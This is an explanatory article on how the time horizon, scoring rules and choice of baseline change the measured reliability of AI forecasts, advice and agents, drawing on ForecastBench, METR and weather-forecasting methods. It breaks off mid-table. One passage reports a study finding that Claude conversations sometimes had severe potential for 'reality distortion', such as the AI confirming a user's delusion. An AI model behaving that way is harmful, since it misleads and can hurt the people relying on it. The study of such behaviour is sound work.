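# How the evaluation horizon changes the measured reliability of AI advice and plans

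## Four meanings of "horizon" and how reliability is scored

The evaluation horizon of an AI output is the span over which someone scores it. People ask language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, for forecasts, advice about health or money, and complete work such as computer programs. How reliable a model looks depends partly on how long the evaluator waits and how much use of the output they examine.

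People use the word "horizon" for four different spans, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others. The first is the time until a prediction can be checked. If a shop owner asks an AI adviser whether her supplier will raise prices, she can check the answer next week or next year. The second is the time between receiving advice and rating it. She can rate advice on settling a quarrel with her business partner as she reads it or a month after following it. The third is the length of a task, measured by how long a person would need to do it. The bookkeeping she hands over might take an accountant ten minutes or ten hours. The fourth is the number of conversations used to judge the adviser. Her own opinion may rest on one, while the company that runs the adviser has a million.

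### Lead time, outcome delay, task length and exposure

*Lead time* is the time between making a forecast and the event it is about. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing test of AI forecasting that varies lead time by design. On each question drawn from a public dataset, a model gives eight forecasts that differ only in the date of the answer, from seven days to ten years ahead. New models join the leaderboard after 50 days because, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), it takes about that long to estimate their performance. By then, only the seven-day and thirty-day dataset answers are known, so a new model's record on these questions covers lead times of at most thirty days.

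The same arithmetic limits a larger claim, made in the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024. Their three-year forecasts can't be scored until July 2027, so parity on this benchmark cannot yet include parity on three-year or ten-year forecasts.

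*Outcome delay* is the time between receiving advice or finished work and measuring its effect. It differs from lead time in that the person acts during the wait. Advice to leave a job can change the outcome being measured, while a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

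A study of AI companionship shows how much early and late measurements can differ. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI that sought a relationship with its users and one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel better in the moment, by 2.53 percentage points. Over a month of use, it had no discernible effect on their emotional health, with an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). Using the first result to predict the second would have suggested a lasting benefit that the study did not find. The researchers also saw somewhat worse emotional health after emotional conversations. They attributed this to repeated use because, in a separate study, a single conversation had no effect on emotional health.

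*Task length* is the time a skilled human needs for a task, and it is a measure of difficulty. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps), publishes the best-known figure based on it, a "50% time horizon" for leading models. This is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Despite its name, the figure measures "the difficulty of a task, rather than the time an AI spends", according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, though many readers take it as the time an agent can work alone. In a note from METR (2026), one of the method's main developers describes it as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

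The difference between human task time and agent running time is large in practice. The website Ftrain quotes Anthropic, the maker of Claude, comparing METR's estimate for one of its models with the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. METR's estimate was for tasks that take a human nearly five hours. In real use, a stretch of work at the 99.9th percentile lasted about 42 minutes. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and in real use the agent stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. The gap therefore does not by itself show that users were holding the agent back or that METR had exaggerated. Later models have passed the five-hour mark, but the two numbers still measure different things.

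*Exposure* is the amount of use over which a failure could occur, measured in turns, hours, runs or conversations. METR distinguishes it from task length by treating a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. An agent that solves 99% of such problems will get about ten of the thousand wrong, even though doing more problems doesn't make any of them harder.

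The confusion is more serious with rare failures, because a small test will often miss them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found severe potential for "reality distortion", such as the AI confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them. A tester who read a thousand conversations at random would have a 47% chance of finding no such case. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate gives about 76,000 cases. The rate counts conversations with the potential to distort someone's beliefs; the researchers could confirm actual distortion less often. The average is also not any one person's risk, because rates vary by topic. The rate of moderate or severe potential for any of the study's three kinds of distortion was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development.

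### Accuracy, calibration, success rate and failure rate

An AI output is reliable at a given horizon to the extent that someone who acts on it will find it correct, useful or safe when it is scored at that point. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition from safety engineering. Under that definition, reliability is separate from average task success and depends on whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it is likely to fail, and does limited damage when it does. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in this kind of reliability. That is a good reason to distinguish several quantities that people often combine when they call an AI "reliable".

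*Accuracy* is how close forecasts come to what happens. *Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches actual frequency. If an adviser is well calibrated, 80% of the events it calls 80% likely will occur. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose the adviser gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, and ten at 60% and gets six right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the average calibration error is 10 points.

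An adviser can be well calibrated without being informative. If 30% of suppliers raise their prices in a typical year, an adviser that answers "30%" for every supplier is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which suppliers are more likely to raise their prices. That ability is called discrimination, and a shop owner choosing between suppliers needs it more than calibration.

The usual measure of reliability on tasks is the *success rate*, the share of attempts that meet the standard. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half has a success rate of 50%, but so does an agent with an even chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two with a consistency measure, (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a single task over repeated runs. Averaged over tasks, it is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. The first agent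 is far easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

A *failure rate* counts failures per unit of exposure. Aviation regulators use this measure, and Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Both the unit and the kind of failure have to be explicit. If an agent takes two hundred steps in a run, failing in 1% of runs is very different from failing in 1% of steps. And as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes, most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, so a count that treats a formatting slip and a deleted database alike will mostly reflect the minor failures.

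### The Brier score and CRPS

The Brier score, (f − o)², is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of events that either happen or do not. Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the adviser gives an 80% chance that the supplier will raise prices. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the supplier raises them and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster can score 0.25 without using any information about the event.

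The score is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) average only by stating what they believe. When the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 otherwise, for an average of 0.16. A forecaster who rounds up to 100% averages 0.20.

Because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, it can worsen with lead time while calibration stays perfect. Suppose the adviser's stated probabilities are exactly right at every lead time. A week ahead, it has enough information to give forecasts of 90%, which have an average Brier score of 0.09. A year ahead, it has less information and gives forecasts of 60%, which average 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. A user who checked only calibration would miss this change.

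For questions with numerical answers, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) describes it as the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. The formula is ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz, where F(z) is the forecast probability that the answer is z or less, y is the true answer, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise.

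Suppose the adviser gives a 50% chance that a repair will take two days and a 50% chance that it will take four, and the repair takes three. Between two and three days, the forecast probability that the repair is finished is 0.5 and the right value is 0, which contributes 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. Between three and four days, the forecast is still 0.5 but the right value is 1, which contributes another 0.25. The CRPS is the sum, 0.5 days.

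If the repair instead takes ten days, the stretch from two to four days contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The adviser was certain that the repair would be over by day four, so the stretch from four to ten days contributes 1 × 6 = 6, for a total of 6.5 days. A Brier score on the question "will it take more than five days?" would be 1, the worst possible, whether the repair took ten days or a hundred, while CRPS keeps growing with the size of the miss. Large misses are more likely at long lead times, so the choice between the two scores can determine which model is judged better. In a simulated world, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better by the Brier score and worse by CRPS at the longest lead time.

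### How a pooled average can rank the worse system first

Reports of AI performance often give one average over everything the system did. When two systems have faced different mixes of short-horizon and long-horizon questions, that average can rank them in the wrong order. The example below uses invented numbers.

| System | Short questions | Brier score, short | Long questions | Brier score, long | Pooled Brier score |
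|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.112 |
| B | 20 | 0.08 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.176 |

System B is better on both short and long questions, but System A has a much better pooled score because nine in ten of its questions were short. If both systems had equal numbers of short and long questions, B would score better, at 0.14 to A's 0.16. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises just as easily with success rates, when one agent's tests consist mostly of ten-minute tasks and another's of ten-hour tasks.

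*An IRT forecasting model*, which borrows its methods from educational testing, notes that a forecaster's mean Brier score depends on which events they choose to forecast. Forecasting researchers have known about this general problem for some time. ForecastBench ran into it as newer models answered questions that earlier participants had never seen. Its organisers now use a difficulty-adjusted score, which penalises poor forecasts less on hard questions and gives less credit for good forecasts on easy ones. Dominus reports that in their simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

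Different question sets do not always distort a comparison, but this has to be checked. The superforecasters' market questions, which come from prediction platforms, had no overlap with those the AI systems answered. Dominus checked whether this difference had made the humans look better and found that correcting for it changed their score by 0.0006, compared with a margin of 0.0173 over the market's own prices. Even an adjusted average cannot show the lead time at which a system's advantage runs out, which requires separate scores for each horizon.

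Even when each lead time is scored separately, the scores are hard to compare, because questions about the more distant future are not always harder. A forecaster who gives 5% to an event with a 5% chance of happening within ten years will average a Brier score of 0.0475. One who gives 50% to a toss-up next week will score 0.25. The first score is better, without that forecaster necessarily having more foresight. Asking the same question at every lead time, as ForecastBench does with its dataset questions, only partly solves this problem. One of its questions asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. World records seldom fall in any given month, so a forecaster who knows nothing about swimming can answer "almost certainly" and expect an excellent score, though the same answer would be reckless over ten years.

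## The choice of baseline

Because easy questions can earn a good Brier score without foresight, evaluators compare a forecast with a simple alternative, called the baseline. The usual comparison is the skill score:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast ÷ average error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill. If the shop owner's adviser averages a Brier score of 0.10 and the baseline averages 0.20, the adviser's skill is 0.5, because it removes half of the baseline's error.

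The result depends on the baseline as much as on the forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives scores from April 2026 on questions taken from prediction platforms: about 0.059 for the best AI system and 0.039 for the superforecasters. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the AI system's skill against that baseline was 0.76. Against the superforecasters, its skill was −0.51. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the second comparison.)

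### Climatology, persistence and damped persistence

Weather forecasters mostly use two baselines. Climatology always predicts the long-run average, such as the normal temperature for the date. Persistence predicts that the present state will continue, so tomorrow will be as warm as today. Persistence is usually harder to beat at short lead times, but climatology becomes harder to beat once the present state is no longer a good guide to the future. How long this takes depends on the quantity being forecast, from hours for a rain shower to months for the temperature of deep water.

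Damped persistence combines the two. It starts from today's departure from the average and shrinks it as the lead time grows. If the shop's sales are £100 above average today, damped persistence might predict sales £80 above average tomorrow and £11 above average in ten days.

*Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) sets out when climatology is the more accurate baseline and when persistence is. Forecasters generally agreed that skill should be measured against the most accurate simple method available. The best mix of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, so forecasts get lower skill scores when measured against it. Meteorologists had known this for about thirty years, but Murphy found it had little effect on how they scored forecasts.

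### One forecaster, two opposite curves

To see how much the baseline matters, suppose the shop's daily sales vary around a steady average, with a correlation of r between one day and the next and r^h between days h days apart. Sales are measured as departures from the average, scaled to have a variance of 1. If today's departure is x, the best forecast for h days ahead is r^h × x. The actual departure will be this forecast plus a random part that can't be predicted from today's sales. The forecast accounts for r^(2h) of the total variance of 1, so the random part has a variance of 1 − r^(2h).

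The average squared errors are therefore:

- **forecaster:** 1 − r^(2h), the random part
- **climatology:** 1, the full variance
- **persistence:** 1 + 1 − 2r^h = 2(1 − r^h), the variance of the difference between two days

Skill against climatology is 1 − (1 − r^(2h)) = r^(2h), which falls as the lead time grows. For skill against persistence, it helps to write the forecaster's error as (1 − r^h)(1 + r^h). Dividing by 2(1 − r^h) leaves (1 + r^h)/2, so the skill is (1 − r^h)/2, which rises with lead time. With r = 0.8, the figures are:

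| Lead time | Forecaster's error | Persistence's error | Skill against climatology | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 3 days | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 10 days | 0.99 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The forecaster's error nearly triples between the first day and the tenth. Over the same period, its skill measured against climatology almost disappears, while its skill measured against persistence more than quadruples.

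The two baselines are equally good when 2(1 − r^h) = 1, or r^h = 1/2. For r = 0.8 this happens at about 3.1 days, where the forecaster has a skill of 0.25 against both. Persistence is the harder baseline to beat at shorter horizons, and climatology is harder to beat at longer ones.

The high score at ten days requires almost no foresight. Always predicting average sales has an error of 1, which gives it a skill of 0.44 against persistence at that lead time. The forecaster makes the best possible use of today's sales and gets 0.45. Its forecast, r^h × x, is damped persistence, so its skill against that baseline is zero at every lead time.

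### What happens in real forecasts

Real forecasts often show the rising curve. *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net* (2026) compares a neural network's short-range rain forecasts with persistence. At 7.5 minutes, the network's typical error was 47% larger than persistence's. The two errors were equal at about 31 minutes, and by 85 minutes the network's was 13% smaller. *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026) found that skill in forecasting fast-changing clouds rose over twelve hours, even against a stronger baseline that moves the current clouds along instead of leaving them in place. The paper attributes the rise to the baseline getting weaker.

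A drought study shows how misleading such a curve can be. In *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026) forecast an index that compares the recent balance of rainfall and evaporation in Bangladesh with what is normal for the season. One of their models used XGBoost, a common machine-learning method built from decision trees. The table gives this model's results for the three-month version of the index, averaged over five training runs. The "average" is calculated over the test period, so a forecaster could not have known it in advance.

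| Lead time | Skill against the average | Skill against persistence | Drought months detected by XGBoost (of 119) | Drought months detected by persistence (of 119) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.57 | 0.37 | 33.8 | 66 |
| 2 months | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.6 | 38 |
| 3 months | −0.12 | 0.44 | 0 | 22 |

The skill of 0.44 at three months was the study's highest against persistence, yet the model detected no droughts, and in four of the five runs it never forecast one. Forecasts near the average do better on squared error because they avoid the very large errors that persistence makes three months ahead. Based on the published figures, always predicting the test period's average would have had a skill of about 0.50 against persistence, better than XGBoost, and would also have detected no droughts.

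The same study shows how hard persistence is to beat when a quantity changes slowly. Each value of the twelve-month index shares eleven months of data with the previous month's value, so the correlation from one month to the next is 0.93. The formula for persistence's error then implies that persistence has a skill of 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86 against the average, and Ahnaf and Sarkar measured 0.85. Their best model had a skill of 0.87 against the average but only 0.15 against persistence, with an interval that included zero.

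Skill against persistence can also peak and then fall. Scariolo (2026), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical–Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support*, forecast soil moisture at a site in southern Italy. The model's error was 13.6% smaller than that of persistence at one hour, 27.4% smaller at three hours, 9.4% smaller at one day and 1.2% smaller at one week. (These percentages use the square root of the average squared error. The squared version used above would give figures nearly twice as large, so readers need to know which version a study uses.)

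Scariolo attributes the peak to the information available to the model. Over a few hours, the model could base its forecasts on water already moving through the soil, but beyond about a day, the outcome depended increasingly on rain that had not yet fallen. When Scariolo gave the model the actual future rainfall, its advantage at one day rose from 9.4% to 33.4%. Persistence also stayed strong at this site. Even after a week, it accounted for about 64% of the variation in soil moisture, so the model could gain little by moving its forecasts toward the average.

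A slightly smaller error than the baseline's did not guarantee better decisions. At three days, the model's error was 4.4% smaller than that of persistence. But when the soil was drying and close to the irrigation threshold, a rule based on the forecast caught 71% of the later crossings, while a rule based only on present moisture caught 76%.

In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) reduce the skill curve to one number, H*, the longest lead time at which a model still has positive skill against persistence. They forecast particle pollution in a Spanish city one to seven days ahead, updating the models each month as a real service would. The skill of SARIMA, a classical statistical method, was 0.027 at one day, peaked at 0.203 at six days and was 0.192 at seven. XGBoost's skill was −0.192 at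 one day but between 0.067 and 0.137 at five to seven days.

Both models have an H* of seven days by this definition, although one predicted the next day's pollution less accurately than persistence did. García Crespi and colleagues warn against reading H* without the full curve. A deeper problem with using persistence as the baseline is that always predicting the average beats it once r^h falls below 1/2, and at every longer lead time. A forecaster with no information about the present could therefore have an H* equal to the longest lead time tested. The forecast-skill horizon avoids this problem because it uses climatology as its baseline.

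Damped persistence is often the most revealing test. Nowak, Koldunov and colleagues (2026), in *HClimRep-Ocean*, trained an AI model to reproduce a physical simulation of the ocean and scored it against all three baselines. For sea-surface temperature, the conclusions were:

- **persistence:** the AI model was better after day 7, with an error 30% smaller at 15 days and 50% smaller at 30 days
- **climatology:** the AI model was better until day 24
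- **damped persistence:** the AI model was worse at every lead time, with an error of 0.61 °C against 0.53 °C at 15 days

The researchers had tuned the damping on the test data, which favoured the baseline, and the AI model received no information about the weather after the start of each forecast. But the AI model did beat damped persistence on surface currents, whose present state soon stops being informative. Its error at 15 days was 18% smaller. This is much better evidence that the model had learned how the ocean moves than is its large advantage over plain persistence in predicting temperature.

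The choice of baseline changed how well computer models appeared to have forecast the strong El Niño of 1997–98, a warming of the tropical Pacific. A report in *Science* said afterwards that the models had won "big". Landsea and Knaff (2000), in *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting*, compared twelve models with a simple regression they had built from past averages, present conditions and recent trends. At a lead time of six to eight months, a leading physical model had a typical error of 1.11 °C, against 2.06 °C for persistence and 1.06 °C for the regression. Most of the models beat persistence, but none beat the regression at any lead time up to eight months.

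The regression did as well as the physical models and was far cheaper to run. That would matter to a forecasting centre deciding what to pay for, even though there were only seven forecasts at each lead time and a regression with trends is arguably more than a naive baseline.

Sometimes a model's advantage over the baseline changes little with lead time. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compared forecasts for 38 homes in Iraq with a baseline that predicts the same use as on that weekday in the last observed week. The best model cut the baseline's error by about 25% one day ahead, and the best system still cut it by about 20% on average over 30 days. Household use varies a lot from day to day, but its underlying level changes slowly, so the baseline was weak even one day ahead and did not get much worse at longer lead times.

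### Baselines for AI forecasts, advice and tasks

For AI forecasts of events, the base rate takes the place of climatology and the status quo that of persistence. Suppose suppliers of a certain kind have a 5% chance of changing their prices in any month. Asked whether a supplier will change its prices within a month, a status-quo forecaster says 0% and has an average Brier score of 0.05, while a base-rate forecaster says 5% and averages 0.0475. Over a year the chance of at least one change is 46%, so the status-quo forecaster averages 0.46 and the base-rate forecaster, who says 46%, averages 0.25.

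The skill of the base rate against the status quo has thus risen from 0.05 to 0.46, though neither forecast uses any information about this particular supplier. An AI model that has learned only how often things change will show the same apparent improvement at long lead times. It has to beat the base rate for the same period to show that it uses information about the specific case.

A market price is usually harder to beat than either, because traders have already combined the base rate with the news. But markets cover only some questions, and a price set by a handful of traders may be inaccurate. Where a good price exists, anyone can look it up, so an evaluation should measure what the AI adds to it.

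Advice needs a different kind of baseline because nobody can observe what a person who acted on it would have done without it. The best substitute is a similar group, chosen at random, that receives no advice. Comparing people only with their own earlier condition amounts to using a persistence baseline, which assumes they would have stayed the same without the advice. This comparison becomes more misleading as the outcome delay grows.

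Suppose the shop owner asks for help when a quarrel has raised her stress from its usual 4 out of 10 to 8. An hour later she would still be near 8 without help, so a before-and-after comparison is roughly accurate. A month later she might be at 5 without help. If people who took the advice average 4.8 by then, the before-and-after comparison would show a benefit of 3.2 points, when the true benefit is 0.2.

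Researchers can also give the comparison group an unrelated conversation with the same AI. This separates the effect of the advice from the effect of having a conversation. If people benefit from the attention alone, the advice will look better compared with no conversation than with an unrelated one, and both results can be correct. Someone deciding whether to use the adviser at all may care about the comparison with no conversation, while a developer trying to improve its recommendations needs the comparison with an unrelated one.

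For tasks, the natural baseline is a human expert with the same instructions and tools. Experts also fail more often on long tasks, so an agent's success rate can fall as tasks get longer even while its performance relative to experts improves. In a hypothetical example, an agent fails on 10% of one-hour tasks where experts fail on 5%, and on 50% of ten-hour tasks where experts also fail on 50%. Its success rate drops from 90% to 50%, but its failure rate goes from twice that of experts to the same as theirs. The 50% success rate is relevant to deciding whether to leave the agent unattended, while the comparison with experts is relevant to choosing between the agent and a contractor.

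### When the forecast is a copy of the market price

A baseline can also leak into the forecasts being compared with it. One version of ForecastBench includes the market price in the question. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. The model gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point.

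The small size of the deviation matters as well as the correlation. A model that added ten points to every market price would correlate perfectly with the market but could still score much better or worse than it. GPT-4.5's forecasts were so close to the market price that it had almost no room to do either. If the market price is 50% and the model's forecast is 50.5%, the model's Brier score is 0.245 when the event happens and 0.255 when it does not, compared with 0.25 for the market. Even when the event happens, the model's skill relative to the market on that question is only 0.02, compared with zero for an exact copy of the price.

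A model that only repeats a prediction market's prices can still score well against a baseline weaker than the market. If those prices average a Brier score of 0.06, the model has a skill of 0.76 against always saying 50%, but all of that skill comes from the traders. A curve of the model's skill against lead time would likewise be the market's curve, and wouldn't measure how far ahead the model can forecast by itself.

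The prices in the test were typically ten days old when the forecasts were due, and Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could do better by looking up the current price. Ten days of missed news may be decisive for a question that closes in two weeks, but will usually matter little for one that closes in several years. Measured against live prices, a model that copied the old ones would therefore tend to have negative skill at short lead times and approach zero at long ones. A careless reader could mistake this for an improvement in forecasting ability at longer lead times.

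Good Judgment suspects that other systems in the open competition look up live market prices themselves. That would be a sensible way to answer a client's question, but it would make the score a poor guide to how well a system forecasts when there is no market. No one trades on whether the shop owner's supplier will raise its prices, so the model would have no market price to copy.

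## Skill curves and the limits of prediction in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can ask the same question thousands of times, which few other forecasters can do. To check a forecasting system, a weather service takes one variable, such as air temperature over the northern hemisphere, and collects forecasts from many start dates. It averages the scores of all the one-day forecasts, then of all the two-day forecasts, and so on. A skill curve plots these averages against lead time. Every point covers the same variable, region and start dates, so a changing mix of easy and hard questions can't distort the curve.

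### The anomaly correlation and the useful range

For large-scale weather patterns, the standard score is the anomaly correlation. The forecaster subtracts climatology from the forecast map and from the map of what happened, then correlates the two maps of departures:

anomaly correlation = Σwfa ÷ √(Σwf² × Σwa²)

Here f is the forecast departure at one point, a is the actual departure, and w is the area the point represents. Both departures are measured from their average over the map. A forecast that puts every warm and cold patch in the right place scores 1, and one with no information about them averages 0. If the score used raw temperatures instead of departures, a forecast would get credit for showing that Norway is colder than Spain.

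By convention, a forecast is useful if its anomaly correlation is at least 0.6. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) explains that below this threshold, forecasters consider the predicted positions of weather systems too inaccurate to be of value. The threshold is easier to interpret as a squared error. If the forecast and actual departures from climatology both have a variance of 1, the forecast's average squared error is 2 × (1 − anomaly correlation), while climatology's average squared error is 1. A forecast at the threshold therefore has an error of 0.8 and a skill of 0.2 against climatology, and a forecast with a correlation of 0.5 has no skill.

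The correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the forecast departures. Halving every one leaves the correlation at 0.6 but cuts the squared error from 0.8 to 0.65. As with the drought forecasts, a model can lower its squared error just by forecasting values closer to the average.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a stricter threshold of 0.8. It reports the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height falls to that value. The 500 hPa height is the altitude, about 5.5 km, at which air pressure is 500 hectopascals, about half its sea-level value, and it is a standard summary of the large-scale flow. At the 0.6 threshold, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the useful range of Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather at 9.3 days.

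Over the long run, weather forecasts have gained about one day of useful lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast is now roughly as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI models lead ECMWF's physics-based model by about a third of a day, or about three years of progress at the long-run rate.

These figures depend on the threshold. For rainfall, ECMWF chose one threshold so that single forecasts would cross it at three to four days, and another so that probability forecasts would cross it at about seven days, so neither number is the point at which rain becomes unpredictable. The thresholds are useful for tracking progress from year to year, provided the weather itself has not become easier or harder to forecast.

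To separate changes in the weather from changes in the model, Haiden and colleagues also score forecasts from a fixed, older version of ECMWF's system. When the rainfall scores began to fall in 2022, the older system's scores fell too, which suggested that the weather had become harder to predict rather than that the model had become worse.

### What a smaller initial error buys

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, which always contains errors. While they are small, these errors grow in proportion to their size, so they double in a fixed time. If the initial error is e, the doubling time is d, and the forecast stops being useful when its error reaches L, its useful range is:

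T = d × log₂(L ÷ e)

Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches L. If the initial error is 1/64 of L, the forecast lasts for six doublings, or 12 days. If better observations halve the initial error, it lasts for seven doublings, or 14 days. Extending the forecast by ten days would require an initial error 1/32 as large. In practice, errors grow more slowly as they near their maximum, when the forecast differs from the real weather as much as two random days from the same season differ from each other.

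Estimates of how long forecast errors take to double have become shorter. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) list estimates of five days from 1966, three days from 1969, about two days from 1982 and as little as 1.5 days from 2002. The two-week limit on weather prediction came from the 1966 estimate, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* by Vonich and Hakim (2026), though people often credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz.

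Despite the shorter doubling time, forecasts in the 2002 study had some skill up to about three weeks ahead, after correction for the model's systematic errors. In the formula, the useful range depends on both the initial error and the doubling time, so a smaller initial error can make up for faster error growth.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones, and that this limits how far ahead forecasts can reach. If errors of every size doubled in two days, each halving of the initial error would add two days of lead time, and forecasters could reach any lead time by halving the error enough times.

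An error in the position of a single cloud soon makes the forecast of that cloud worthless. The error then spreads to the surrounding storms, more slowly to the weather system that contains them, and more slowly still to the flow around the hemisphere. In Lorenz's model, cloud-sized motions were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. Better observations remove errors at ever smaller scales, but errors grow fastest at those scales.

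Lecture slides from ECMWF (2017) calculate when this leads to a finite limit. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller features, and E(k) the energy of the motion at that scale. The time an error takes to spread to features twice as large is roughly k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2). If the energy falls with wavenumber as k^(−p), this time is proportional to k^((p−3)/2).

For p = 5/3, the time is proportional to k^(−2/3), so each halving of feature size multiplies it by 0.63. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of the largest ones to the largest themselves. Removing errors from successively smaller features then buys:

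- **first halving of size:** 5.0 days
- **second:** 3.1 days
- **third:** 2.0 days
- **fourth:** 1.2 days
- **fifth:** 0.8 days

These add up to about 12.2 days. All the remaining halvings together add only another 1.3, for a limit of 13.5 days. With p = 3, every halving would add five days and there would be no limit. Buizza and Leutbecher note that the atmosphere's energy falls with an exponent close to 3 at the largest scales and about 5/3 at scales below those of ordinary weather systems. The gain from each halving therefore starts to shrink at the smaller scales.

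According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with results for a "5/3" energy spectrum. Later researchers extended the model and, as Buizza and Leutbecher report, still found a finite limit to predictability. They disagree more about how much that limit matters today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) compared a modified version of the model with detailed simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors in the large-scale flow may often spoil regional forecasts before small-scale errors have time to spread to larger scales. If so, forecasters can still improve regional forecasts a good deal by estimating the large-scale flow more accurately.

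### Estimating the limit with a perfect model

The forecast-skill horizon is a practical limit that depends on current observations, models and methods, and it can move when any of them improves. The predictability limit is intrinsic to the atmosphere, and nobody can measure it directly because every real forecast also contains avoidable errors.

Researchers estimate the limit of prediction by running a model once and treating the result as the real atmosphere. They then change the starting state very slightly, run the same model again and measure how far the second run departs from the first. Because the same model produces both runs, all the divergence comes from the change in the starting state, not from model error. The limit is the lead time at which the two runs are no more alike than two randomly chosen states. Lorenz (1975) describes how the first estimates of error growth came from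 comparing runs of very simple models in this way.

Vonich and Hakim summarise more recent results. In models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Another study found that cutting errors in the initial conditions to a tenth of their current size would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Buizza and Leutbecher cite a much coarser model that gave a limit of about 45 days under a more sensitive definition, which counts any detectable difference between the forecast probabilities and climatology.

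The method's weakness is that it estimates how far ahead the model's weather can be predicted, which may differ from the limit for the real atmosphere. If errors grow too slowly in the model, perhaps because it doesn't simulate small storms, the estimated limit will be too long.

### Why the forecast-skill horizon depends on what is forecast

Buizza and Leutbecher measured the practical limit of prediction with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts that begin from slightly different initial conditions. They ran the ensemble for 32 days from each of 107 start dates over a year and corrected the forecasts for the model's average error. For each variable, they compared the ensemble with a climatological ensemble made from 20 years of past weather, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a probabilistic forecast. They defined the forecast-skill horizon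 as the lead time at which the ensemble's advantage was no longer statistically significant at the 99% level.

The table gives some of their results in days. Temperature and wind are at a height of about 1.5 km. A ">" means the ensemble still had skill at the longest lead time they could test.

| Variable and region | At one moment | Eight-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, north | 21 | 26 |
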